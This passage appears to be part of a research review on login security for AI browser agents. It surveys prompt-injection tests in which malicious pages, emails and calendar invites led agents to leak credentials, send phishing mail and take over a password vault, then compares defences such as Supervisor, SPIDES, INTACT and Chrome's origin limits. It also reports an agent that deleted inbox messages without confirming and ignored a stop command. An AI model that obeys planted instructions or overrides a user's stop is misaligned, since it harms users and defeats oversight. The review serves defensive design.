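Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how much of a user's browser an agent can reach. In January and February 2026 they built test websites on separate domains and tried seven products by hand: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet.

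All seven agents had access to pages as the signed-in user would see them. Atlas in Agent Mode had this access only after the user switched it to a logged-in state, but that setting then persisted.

The products differed much more in whether they kept sites apart. The browser's same-origin policy stops a page's scripts from reading another site's content, even when the page displays that content in an embedded frame. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all read such frames regardless of where they came from. An agent that can read one site and type into another can carry information between them in ways the browser blocks for ordinary scripts. Protecting the user then depends on the agent resisting instructions to do so.

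The researchers built a working attack on Atlas in which one site used the agent to take content from another. An outer page could take content from a frame inside it, and the reverse also worked, so an advertisement in a frame could take information from the page around it. The stolen content could include text the user had typed into a form.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the other conditions for the attack, but the researchers didn't find an instruction that those agents would follow. They hadn't tried to develop a sophisticated one, so the result isn't strong evidence that the three were safe. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page, which the researchers considered especially dangerous.

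The safer products could do less. Firefox AI Mode sent the model only the text of the outer page, and only when the user pressed a button, so it couldn't complete a login or an order. Comet was in between on typing, since it typed text when the user asked but wouldn't type passwords.

The tests show what each agent did on a few pages, not how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. In many cases the researchers couldn't tell whether an agent was unable to do something or declined to do it, and an agent that refused might comply with a cleverer instruction. The products have also changed since the tests, and OpenAI has announced that it is withdrawing Atlas. The paper still ends by recommending that users avoid agentic browsers for now.

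### Demonstrations by Zenity and LayerX

Two security companies later demonstrated attacks on accounts that were already open. In June 2026, LayerX tested six products: Atlas, Comet, the Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, a malicious page persuaded each agent that it was playing a game in which the usual rules didn't apply. The page then led the agent to the user's signed-in account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. All six agents copied out login credentials they found there, and none flagged a problem.

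LayerX had planted the stolen file, which was harmless, but the test shows that protecting only the login form is not enough, because accounts often contain other credentials. Even if the GitHub password had stayed in a vault, the agent would still have found the keys stored in the account.

Zenity presented its demonstrations at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. It placed instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts, and tested Atlas, Comet, the Claude extension, Chrome with Gemini and Edge with Copilot. The researchers collected emailed codes and made agents send phishing emails from the user's account, publish private code and delete rented servers.

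In Comet, the researchers used the agent to take all the passwords from a user's 1Password account and change its master password. SC Media doesn't explain how the agent reached the account, and nothing in its report suggests that the researchers went through the approval process described above. 1Password's Claude integration removes the extension's menus from any tab the agent controls, so that the agent can't click through them. It is unknown whether that would have stopped this attack. A password manager is also an account, and if the agent can reach it while it is unlocked, every password in it is at risk.

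The vendors responded very differently to the three sets of findings.

| Vendor | Washington study | Zenity | LayerX, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Declined the report | Did not fix every flaw | Fixed the problem |
| Perplexity | Declined the report | Fixed access to local files, but not every flaw | Closed the report without acting |
| Anthropic | Did not respond | Did not fix every flaw | Tried to fix it, unsuccessfully |
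| Google | Discussed the findings | Fixed every flaw | Not tested |
| Microsoft | Discussed the findings | Did not fix every flaw | Not tested |

OpenAI declined the Washington report because it didn't consider the attack a complete prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's paper lists Perplexity as not replying, but the University of Washington's later article reports that the company declined. The vendors that didn't fix some of the flaws Zenity reported said they couldn't reproduce them, didn't think them worth fixing or had seen them before.

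Most of these organisations have something to sell. Zenity sells security for AI agents and LayerX sells browser security, so both benefit when agents look dangerous. Both reported successful attacks without saying how often attempts failed, and the LayerX results come from news coverage of its own claims. 1Password has a commercial partnership with Perplexity on Comet, the browser in which Zenity took over a 1Password account. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the Washington research. Microsoft's Edge with Copilot was among the more restricted products in that study, although the researchers also reported that it was the only one to read freely across tabs from different sites.

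These interests are a reason to doubt that the attacks are common, but the three groups agree about the weakness. In each case, the agent used access the user had already given it, so the attacker didn't need a fake login form.

For the order errand, the findings support using a separate profile that starts signed out, filling in only the shop's login from the vault, and signing out afterwards. That profile should not be signed in to the user's inbox or the password manager's own account. An agent that followed an instruction planted on the shop's page could then not reach the user's bank or emailed codes, but it could still reach everything in the shop account, including the stored card.

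## Checks on login that run outside the model

An instruction such as "be careful with passwords" in an agent's prompt is just more text for the model to weigh, and a page can offer reasons to set it aside. A rule enforced by software works on the model's output instead. The model proposes an action, such as typing a password into a field, and a separate program decides whether the browser carries it out. In the earlier notation, the browser executes *aₜ* only if

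*C*(*aₜ*, *T*, *F*) = allow

where *C* is the check, *T* the user's task and *F* any facts the check can consult, such as a saved address. A deceptive page may still persuade the model to propose the action, but the action also has to pass the check.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes this kind of enforcement as constraining what happens, without having to predict the model's behavior. It requires complete mediation, meaning every protected action goes through the check. An agent can submit a login form by clicking a button, pressing Enter or running a script in the page, so a check that covers only clicks can be bypassed with the other two.

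Hossen built a simple check for the access approvals described earlier. A fixed program with no model in it reads only the user's task. It permits a third party's access only if the task names that party and the account, and a new address for account events only if the task gives the address. A page can't influence the result, but the program recognises only these two forms of request, so users have to restate anything vaguer. Hossen didn't measure how often they would need to. A similar rule for logins might accept "log in to the library site and renew my books" and reject "renew my books", although both clearly involve the account.

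### How Supervisor works

Wu, Hong and colleagues built Supervisor, a module to defend against AgentBait. It sits between the agent's reasoning and the browser and uses a model to interpret ordinary requests.

1. Before the agent starts, Supervisor derives two limits from the user's request. One is the riskiest kind of action allowed: navigation, risky clicks such as downloads and authorisations, or writing and submitting content. The other is the most sensitive data allowed: generic text, personal information such as a phone number, or highly sensitive data such as a card number.
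2. It extracts known facts from the user's background information, such as the email address that should receive a job application.
3. When the agent is about to use a button or form, Supervisor compares the surrounding text with those facts.
4. It works out what a proposed click would do, and rates the sensitivity of any text the agent is about to type.
5. If the action exceeds a limit or the page contradicts a fact, Supervisor blocks the action and issues a warning that names the problem.

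Suppose a user asks an agent to fill in a customer survey, and a pop-up asks for identity verification. Wu, Hong and colleagues show Browser Use giving away personal details in this situation. Supervisor would let the agent write and submit answers, because a survey requires that. But it would block an identity number, because opinions about a shop are generic text, or personal information at most, and an identity number exceeds that sensitivity limit. If the background information also said that the survey never asks for identification, the pop-up would contradict a known fact. A pop-up that asked only for a phone number might get through.

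### Supervisor's results

Without a defence, AgentBait's attacks succeeded in 67.5% of cases. Supervisor reduced that rate by 78.1% on average, which leaves roughly 15%. It increased running time by 7.7% and lowered the average completion rate on 500 harmless tasks from 81.7% to 79.0%. The paper doesn't report whether any of those tasks needed a login, so the small drop is weak evidence that Supervisor lets legitimate logins through.

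Wu, Hong and colleagues compared Supervisor with four other defences. A safety prompt that told the agent, among other things, to verify a website before submitting personal information left task completion almost unchanged at 81.4% but reduced attacks the least. AGrail, an earlier defence that writes a safety checklist for each task and tests every action against it, reduced attack success by 63.9%, which was less than Supervisor did. It also interfered with more harmless tasks than Supervisor, lowering completion to 72.4%.

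In one job-application task, the official process needed no sensitive data, according to the background information, but a pop-up then required an identity number. Supervisor detected the contradiction. AGrail, whose checklist emphasised completeness, including filling in every field, missed it.

The benchmark suits Supervisor well, however. In four of AgentBait's five task patterns, the user's prompt contains a fact or restriction that conflicts with the page or its demand, and Supervisor checks for such conflicts. Some prompts prohibit disclosing sensitive information, which few real users would think to write. In the fifth pattern, the demand seems compatible with everything the agent has been told. The same is often true of false login notices, but the paper doesn't report Supervisor's results for this pattern separately.

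### Where Supervisor still relies on a model

Supervisor's blocks take effect regardless of what the agent's own model concludes, but Supervisor relies on other model calls to decide what to block. It uses four prompts to set the limits, compare the page with the facts, interpret clicks and rate the typed text. Changing the model behind these prompts made little difference. On 100 tasks, the average attack success rate stayed between 16.6% and 18.2% across seven models, and the small Qwen3-8B did as well as GPT-5. Wu, Hong and colleagues conclude that the design matters more than the model's ability. That seems plausible, because for each prompt the model only has to answer a narrow question with a few possible answers.

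A more capable model might not help against an attacker who knows about Supervisor. Two of the four prompts include text from the page, so the page's author can write text aimed at them. The other two are harder to influence because the prompt that sets the limits takes only the user's request as input, and the one that rates typed text takes only that text. The experiments didn't include attackers who adapted to the defence.

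Supervisor also made mistakes when nobody had targeted it. Wu, Hong and colleagues examined 50 attacks that got through and found three kinds of failure:

- On pages with a lot of text, Supervisor missed subtle contradictions, such as a discount that the background information had ruled out.
- It misjudged borderline data, for example by treating "my office address" as generic text.
- It set the wrong limits for vague requests. Given only "complete the form", it allowed personal data and then accepted a malicious field that asked for private information.

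In the last case, the software enforced its limit correctly, but the limit was wrong. "Complete the form" doesn't include the form's purpose, so Supervisor had no basis for evaluating the extra field.

### Labelling data by source and destination

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and where it may go, so it doesn't need to recognise a deceptive page. *SPA* (2026) explains that it covers both confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality rules stop sensitive data from reaching an unauthorised destination, and integrity rules stop untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input. Software labels each piece of data, combines the labels as the agent reads more, and checks the combined label before each action.

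*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this to web agents. The user keeps a list of trusted origins, and the operators of those sites label the parts of their pages. A shop would mark its product heading as trusted and public, a customer review as untrusted, and the last digits of a saved card as readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES treats everything on unlisted sites as untrusted and public.

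The harness shows the model a variable name such as "[var_2]" in place of untrusted or private text. It can hide passwords in the same way. In the tests, each login document was readable only by the user and the site it belonged to, and the model could refer to it without seeing it.

If the model needs a hidden value, a second model without access to the browser can process it and return an answer that also stays hidden. The agent can instead reveal the value, but its context then becomes as untrusted or private as that value for the rest of the task.

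Before each action, the harness checks two conditions:

- **Trusted action.** Neither the agent's context nor the action's input contains untrusted data.
- **Permitted flow.** The origin receiving the data is in *R*_arg ∩ *R*_ctx, where *R*_arg is the set of permitted readers for the hidden values in the action and *R*_ctx is the set for everything revealed to the agent.

Clicking, navigating and submitting on a trusted site must meet the first condition, because the user may be signed in there. Typing without submitting, and any of these actions on an unlisted site, can meet either condition. SPIDES asks the user about actions that don't meet these requirements, and always blocks scripts because it can't predict their effects.

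If the labels and the list of trusted sites are correct, untrusted text can't trigger an action on the user's account or cause private data to be sent to an unauthorised site without the user's approval. This guarantee doesn't depend on how easily the model can be manipulated.

### What SPIDES achieved and what it costs

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites of their own, with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the model would follow the attacker's instructions. In 50 of the attacks, once a planted instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's actions.

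SPIDES blocked every attack with all five models. Without a defence, between about 58% and 96% of attacks succeeded. With SOPGuard, which asks for approval when data crosses between origins, 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded. SOPGuard missed attacks within a single site, such as a private message that told the agent to copy the user's recovery email into a public profile.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES |
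|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

(These figures combine the paper's rates for two kinds of task.)

Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because its provider's safety filters blocked fewer responses. The filters blocked some responses when the input contained credentials or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that material from the main model.

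SPIDES sent the user an average of 1.84 approval requests per completed task, and its 0% attack rate depends on the simulated user having refused every request that an attacker had influenced. Real users will sometimes approve a harmful request. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost, from between $0.17 and $0.66 per task to between $0.37 and $1.42, depending on the model.

The labels are a bigger obstacle to ordinary use. Zverev and colleagues compare them to the accessibility information that many sites already provide, and think most operators could add them. Iqbal is more sceptical, because sites are slow to adopt even established security measures and don't control everything that third-party scripts add to their pages. SPIDES also depends on the user's trusted list being correct. If the user leaves out their bank, SPIDES treats the information on the bank's pages as public,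 and if they add a malicious site, its operator can label an attack as trusted.

Labels also become stricter as an agent reads more, a problem known as label creep. After revealing one customer review, an agent using SPIDES needs approval for every later click on a trusted site. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated agent systems in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* and found a strong association between a system's structure and how much usefulness it lost. Better design may therefore reduce label creep, although the simulation didn't test web agents.

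### Using what the browser already knows

Iqbal's system, INTACT, uses the browser's information about each element's function and origin, so it doesn't need labels from site operators. But when a third party's script adds a form to a shop's page, the browser treats the form as the shop's own, so INTACT records which script created or changed each element. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's usual attribution missed 58.7% of the third-party elements that INTACT identified, and 92.2% of those that could submit a form.

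INTACT then gives the model one element at a time, along with the user's task and a short log of earlier steps. For each element, the model outputs whether the task needs it and what to do with it. The harness rejects any action the element doesn't support, and prompts the user before acting on anything from a third party. A planted note that reads "click the button below" can't cause that click, because the model's input for the button doesn't include the note.

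Iqbal added attacks to 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey them. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. Only 12.8% got through INTACT's planner, and those could at most lead to a request for the user's consent. Most of them involved fields or buttons that the attacker had added. When a third party's script had placed these in the site's own page, over 40% of the attacks got that far, often because a "Continue" button looked like the next step of a form. INTACT would have asked for consent on only 112 of 1,091 harmless tasks.

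The method raised the median planning time from 2.5 to 83.2 seconds and the model cost from $0.0021 to $0.0045 per task. Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel would cut the time to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks, but the true rate may be higher. That figure counts only the 40 tasks where a model rated the conventional plan appropriate and INTACT's plan inappropriate. It leaves out another 69 where the model rated the conventional plan appropriate and INTACT's uncertain. The model rated roughly a third of each planner's plans uncertain, and nobody carried the plans out.

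### Chrome's limits on origins

Google has put some of these ideas into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that gives the agent two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. In the shoe-order errand, Chrome could make the shop read-writable and exclude the user's bank, even if the browser is signed in to both.

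Chrome uses a gating function, which has no access to untrusted web content, to decide which origins are relevant to the task. If an embedded frame comes from any other origin, Chrome doesn't show it to the agent's model. Before the agent moves to a new origin, a model checks whether that origin is relevant to the task. When the agent's model writes a web address, a fixed rule allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private data.

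Chrome also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so a false notice on a page can't reach it directly.

Parker says the first version tracked only the read-writable set. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing Chrome with Gemini early in 2026, found that it could read embedded frames from any origin. Berschadski restates the design in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) but doesn't say whether Chrome now tracks both sets. Neither article reports how many attacks the design stops or how many legitimate tasks it interrupts. Iqbal also points out that the frame rule has a gap, because Chrome treats content as the site's own if a third party's script writes it directly into the site's page.

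### Unnecessary logins and misdirected passwords

The table shows how each check would probably handle an unnecessary login at a genuine site and a password sent to the wrong site. The entries are inferences from each check's design, because none of these studies measured how many unnecessary logins a check prevents.

| Check | Unnecessary login at the genuine site | Password sent to the wrong site |
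|---|---|---|
| Address match in a vault fill | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |
| Fixed rule based on the task text | Stops it if the task names no account | Stops it only if the rule includes the correct address |
| Supervisor | Usually stops it if the request is specific | Stops it only if the known facts reveal the mismatch |
| SPIDES | Stops it only if untrusted text caused it | Asks the user once the agent has revealed text from the fake page |
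| INTACT | Stops it only if third-party content caused it | Doesn't stop it if the attacker runs the whole site |
| Chrome's critic | Probably stops it | Might miss a convincing address |
| Chrome's origin limits | Don't stop it | Stop it if the gating function rejects the site |

A check can stop an unnecessary login only if it compares the action with what the user asked for. If the user wants to know how long a shop allows for returns, Supervisor should limit the agent to generic text and block a password, whatever the page's notice says. SPIDES would probably let the agent sign in if the shop itself displayed the notice, because the shop's operator would label it as trusted.

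The address match is the most dependable check in the table against misdirected passwords. SPIDES seems to have a gap when the user supplies a fake link, as in CredLeakBench, because it treats the user's request as trusted and lets an agent with a trusted context type private data into an unlisted site. The agent could therefore send the password without an approval request, unless it first revealed some of the page's text, perhaps to find the right field. INTACT assumes that the site's operator is honest, so it offers no protection on a cloned shop.

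A developer could cover both failures by combining an address match with limits derived from the request. That would handle the returns question and a look-alike shop, but "sort out my parcel" would still be difficult because it may or may not need the shop account.

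## When the agent should ask the user or hand over the login

When a request is too vague for software to determine whether to log in, the agent has to involve the user. Developers differ on when it should do so and on whether it may enter a credential at all.

### Four policies

The most restrictive policy is for the agent to do no work that requires being signed in. OpenAI adopted it in July 2026 for the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, an agent that browses on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser accepted no credentials, and a task stopped if the site required a login. Attacks such as Zenity's and LayerX's have little to misuse when the agent has no accounts. Gartner, a research company, went further in December 2025 and warned against using AI browsers at all, according to SC Media.

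But this policy rules out many ordinary errands. One of OpenAI's suggested uses was to track a package with a public tracking page and details from the user's connected email account. The agent then doesn't have to log in to the shop account, but it does need access to the user's inbox. OpenAI dropped the policy on 25 August.

Under a looser policy, the agent works in the user's accounts but never enters the credentials. Either the user takes over the browser to type them, or a password manager fills them in. OpenAI now follows this policy in its cloud browser, and Google follows it when its agent uses a remote browser. The main argument for the policy is that a misled agent can't type a password it never had. But the user has to be present to take over, and once logged in, the agent has the same access however the password was entered.

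Other products, such as 1Password's integration with Claude, ask before each login. Travis Media's *Is 1Password for Claude Safe?* notes that the integration offers no standing permission. The user may know things that software can't check, such as whether they have an account at this shop and whether they meant the agent to use it. Asking works only if the user reads the request.

Finally, an agent can sign in freely to accounts that the user approved beforehand, which Google allows for passwords saved in Chrome. The user can decide before any page can influence the choice, and the agent can then work unattended. However, a false notice on an approved site could lead the agent to log in without asking the user.

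### What the vendors' agents do at a login page

Atlas, one of the products in the earlier tests, no longer exists. OpenAI scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026, and the launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), now describes the browser as deprecated. Atlas launched on 21 October 2025, so it lasted less than ten months, not the 20 that SC Media reports. OpenAI's current options include the cloud browser, a browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, and an extension for Chrome and several other browsers. Anthropic and Google still documented their Chrome agents in late August, and Zenity demonstrated its attacks on Perplexity's Comet that month.

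When ChatGPT's cloud browser reaches a login page, it shows the user the login screen. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a separate review model first checks the sign-in request and the destination for signs of phishing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) says the user enters the credentials, password managers work there, and the model never sees the username or password. The browser may stay signed in for later tasks, but ChatGPT asks again before consequential actions such as a payment.

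The ChatGPT desktop app's browser also waits while the user signs in. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, it asks before using a new website unless the user has allowed that host or chosen a more permissive setting. For ChatGPT agent, an older product, OpenAI recommends that users take over to enter sensitive information, and suggests that they either avoid sensitive logins or log out when done.

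Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* offers three modes. Claude can ask before each action, review its own actions and ask when needed, or skip approvals. On some websites it needs approval for every action. The guide contradicts itself about passwords. It says that Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information in every mode, but also that Claude doesn't pause to ask in the third mode. Separate safety advice from Anthropic prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data at all and points users to 1Password for logins. It also recommends using a browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

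**Google.** Gemini in Chrome can use sites where the user is already signed in. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the agent needs permission before Google Password Manager signs it in to a site, and that the password manager doesn't share the password with Gemini. The user can remove any site from Chrome's list of approved sites. In the remote browser, the task stops at a login until the user takes over.

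Google also asks the user to take over before accepting terms of service or creating an account, and tells users to be "extra watchful" when the agent is signed in to financial, legal or medical sites. 9to5Google quotes the company as saying that the agent needs confirmation before it visits certain banking and medical sites on a fixed list, so this rule doesn't depend on the model recognising that a site is sensitive.

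**Perplexity.** The available descriptions of Comet's consumer version are older. In November 2025, The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reported that Comet would ask for permission before logging in to an account or making a purchase. Morales's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* describes settings that let an organisation's administrators require consent case by case, allow Comet to act without confirmation, or limit it to reading on particular domains. That text comes from an apparent copy of Perplexity's help site, so it is weaker evidence than the other vendors' own pages.

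Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could barely see or control. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. None of the 21 research systems they reviewed fully combined little work for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't rely on AI.

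### Whether agents pause when they should

A policy of asking the user is useful only if the agent follows it. The help pages give no figures for how often agents do, and some of their wording is cautious. For example, Google's agent "will try to pause" before a purchase. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case where a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to.

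In a small test in Yan's study, run on 3 August 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed 18 actions from a simulated day and decided which needed the user's approval. It escalated all seven that went beyond the user's task and three of the eleven that the task required. That is a good result, but the model made only one decision per action, and nobody was trying to mislead it.

*SEAM* (2026), a November study of agents that operate computers, tested whether an agent reconsiders when asked. The researchers replayed real runs up to the point where the agent was about to commit to an action, then either let it continue or asked it to choose between submitting and stopping. Asking reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and lowered completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

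The effect depended on where the agent had seen the evidence. When the evidence that the action was harmful was on the current page, agents chose to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks. When they had read it several steps earlier in an email, they chose to stop in only 2% to 14%, and the question had almost no effect.

An unnecessary login may be closer to the harder case, because the main evidence against logging in is the user's request, such as a question about the returns policy, which the agent read before it reached the login form. A developer could repeat the request at the form, but *SEAM* didn't test that fix or any logins prompted by a false notice.

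Having software trigger the pause is also safer than relying on the model to notice that it should ask. Ordinary software can easily recognise login forms, which isn't true of many other consequential actions. If a password manager holds the password and won't release it without approval, the agent can't skip the question, even in a mode where it skips other approvals.

The agent has to pause before it submits the login form. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agent systems at the time ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result. A user can still correct a bad draft at that point, but the agent may already have sent the password to a thief.

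### Takeover on a fake page

Takeover hides the password from the model but doesn't change where the browser sends it. Suppose an agent follows the emailed link to the fake Microsoft form at acmecorp-sharepoint.com-docs.cloud, then stops and asks the user to sign in. If the user types the password, the attacker receives it just as if the agent had typed it. The attacker can also ask for a one-time code on the next screen.

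The user may be less careful than usual. They didn't choose the link, they arrive partway through the task, and they may assume the agent has already checked the page. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web designs, partly supports this concern. Participants supervising an agent were less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and became less aware of the rest of the page. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions as a result. The study wasn't about fake login pages, so it doesn't show how often people would type a password into one.

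OpenAI's phishing check addresses this problem, and Notebookcheck reports that users can inspect the address and a preview of the form before they type anything. Both measures should help, but the review model could miss a convincing copy, and the descriptions of the feature don't give a miss rate. The user could also overlook the wrong ending of the address.

A password manager is more dependable because it doesn't offer a password at the wrong address. The user still has to treat the missing suggestion as a warning and not copy the password in by hand. Ideally, software would compare the address with the saved one before the agent offers to let the user take over. If the addresses didn't match, the agent would report the problem instead of showing the form.

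### What the request should show

A user can't judge a login from a request that leaves out the facts that matter. Here is a poor one:

> The agent needs to sign in to continue. Allow?

It repeats the sort of claim that a false notice would make, and it doesn't say which account the agent would use or what happens afterwards. A better request for the shoe-order errand might look like this:

> **You asked:** "Has my order shipped?"
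>
> **Account:** Northgate Shoes, sam@mail.example
>
> **Page:** https://www.northgate-shoes.example (matches the address saved with this login)
>
> **Agent's reason:** You didn't give an order number, and I found no way to check the order without one.
>
> **Access:** Everything you can do when signed in, including changing orders and using any saved card. I plan only to read the order status.
>
> **Duration:** This task only. The browser will sign out afterwards.
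>
> **Sign in once** · **Enter an order number instead** · **Don't sign in**

In a login request, the software should fill in the user's words, the account and the address, because a misled model could get them wrong. The agent needs to supply only the reason and the plan, which the request labels as the agent's claims. Showing the user's original question next to the reason also makes an unnecessary login easier to spot. For example, "I need to open your account" would look odd next to a question about how long the shop allows for returns.

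The access line should describe what the session permits, even if the agent plans to do much less. The duration should be one the browser enforces. If the page changes after the user approves, the software should check the address again before it enters the password.

OpenAI already shows this kind of detail for payments. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, a feature announced in November. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan.

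*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the contents of a request affect people's decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the user can't see the problem without knowing the file's contents. An unnecessary login at a genuine shop is similarly hard to spot because the account and the address both look right.

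The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
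| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Participants took longer to judge the fuller requests and found them more demanding.

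Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister the analysis, and they recruited unpaid volunteers through social media. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably made participants more alert than someone approving a routine login at home. Even so, participants with the best version approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. For logins, this is a good reason to have software reject a wrong address before anyone sees a request.

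### Repeated prompts and habituation

People who see the same prompt many times may stop reading it, which researchers call habituation. A related problem is approval fatigue, where people tire of deciding and start to allow everything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports fell into both groups. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

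A login request should be short, with the supporting evidence one click away. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on the reasoning that agents displayed because there was too much of it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a study of 12 people that their supervision of agents often slipped without their noticing.

Yan compared ways of asking the user in an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. All supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action, and another saw only the actions a model escalated. The third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private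 information.

| | Asked about every action | Model chose when to ask | User's standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Approved when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions carried out | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The group with the most prompts approved the fewest unrequested actions, which suggests that extra prompts didn't quickly make people careless. But the participants spent only about two minutes on these decisions, so the experiment can't show how they would behave after a month of daily prompts.

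The standing rules had less effect than one might expect, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Selection could explain some of the gap in approval rates, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, but it doesn't explain why more unrequested actions went through overall.

The comparison also isn't fully randomised, because Yan assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group. The difference between that group and the model-review group wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Unrequested actions can also be welcome, and most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group that decided everything approved about 32% of the remaining actions.

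The danger of habituation seems to be a reason for the agent to ask less often about other actions, rather than about logins. An agent may click dozens of times during an errand but sign in only once or twice, and a user is more likely to overlook a login request that follows 20 requests to open a menu or scroll down a page. Asking about logins also takes little time. People took 33 seconds with the best version in Hossain and colleagues' study, so three logins a day would take less than two minutes at that rate. Recovering from a stolen password can take much longer.

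An agent should still apply the necessity test before it asks the user. Otherwise, an attacker could use false notices to make the agent send the user repeated requests, and one careless approval would be enough.

### Consent for a task, a site or a session

Users can give fewer approvals if each one lasts longer. Consent for a task, for example, lasts until the agent finishes it. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025) reports that Comet remembers a permission for the rest of the task. Claude's older side panel is partly similar. The user approves a plan listing the websites Claude may use, and Claude has to ask before adding another.

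Consent for a site lasts until the user withdraws it. Google's list of sites for saved passwords works this way. So does Claude's option to always allow actions on a site, although Claude is still supposed to ask before it enters sensitive information there. Consent of this kind is convenient for a site that the agent uses every week, and software can enforce it by checking the address. But the user approves the site without knowing what future tasks will involve. For example, someone who lets an agent sign in to a shop to check deliveries also lets it sign in when they only want the opening hours.

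Consent for a session lasts as long as the browser stays signed in. Often nobody chooses that length, because it depends on when the website ends the session or the user clears the browser's data. If OpenAI's cloud browser stays signed in after one task, a later task can begin inside the account, with no login form to prompt the agent to ask the user. By then, the user may have forgotten the earlier login.

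For most accounts, the best default is probably for the user to give consent for one task at a time, so that the permission ends when the reason for it does. Someone who checks the same library account every week could reasonably approve that site in advance, if software checks the site's address and the account holds little that an attacker could use. An email inbox can give access to other accounts, so the agent should ask each time it needs to sign in there, even if it uses the inbox daily, and the browser should end the session when the task is done.

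## Limited permissions in place of the user's password

Asking before each login lets the user decide when the agent signs in, but signing in with a password still gives the agent access to the whole account. The user can't limit it to reading orders, for example. Some services instead offer a scoped token, a revocable credential that permits only stated actions for a limited time. The agent's software sends the token in place of the password, and the service refuses any request the token doesn't cover.

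### Impersonation and delegation

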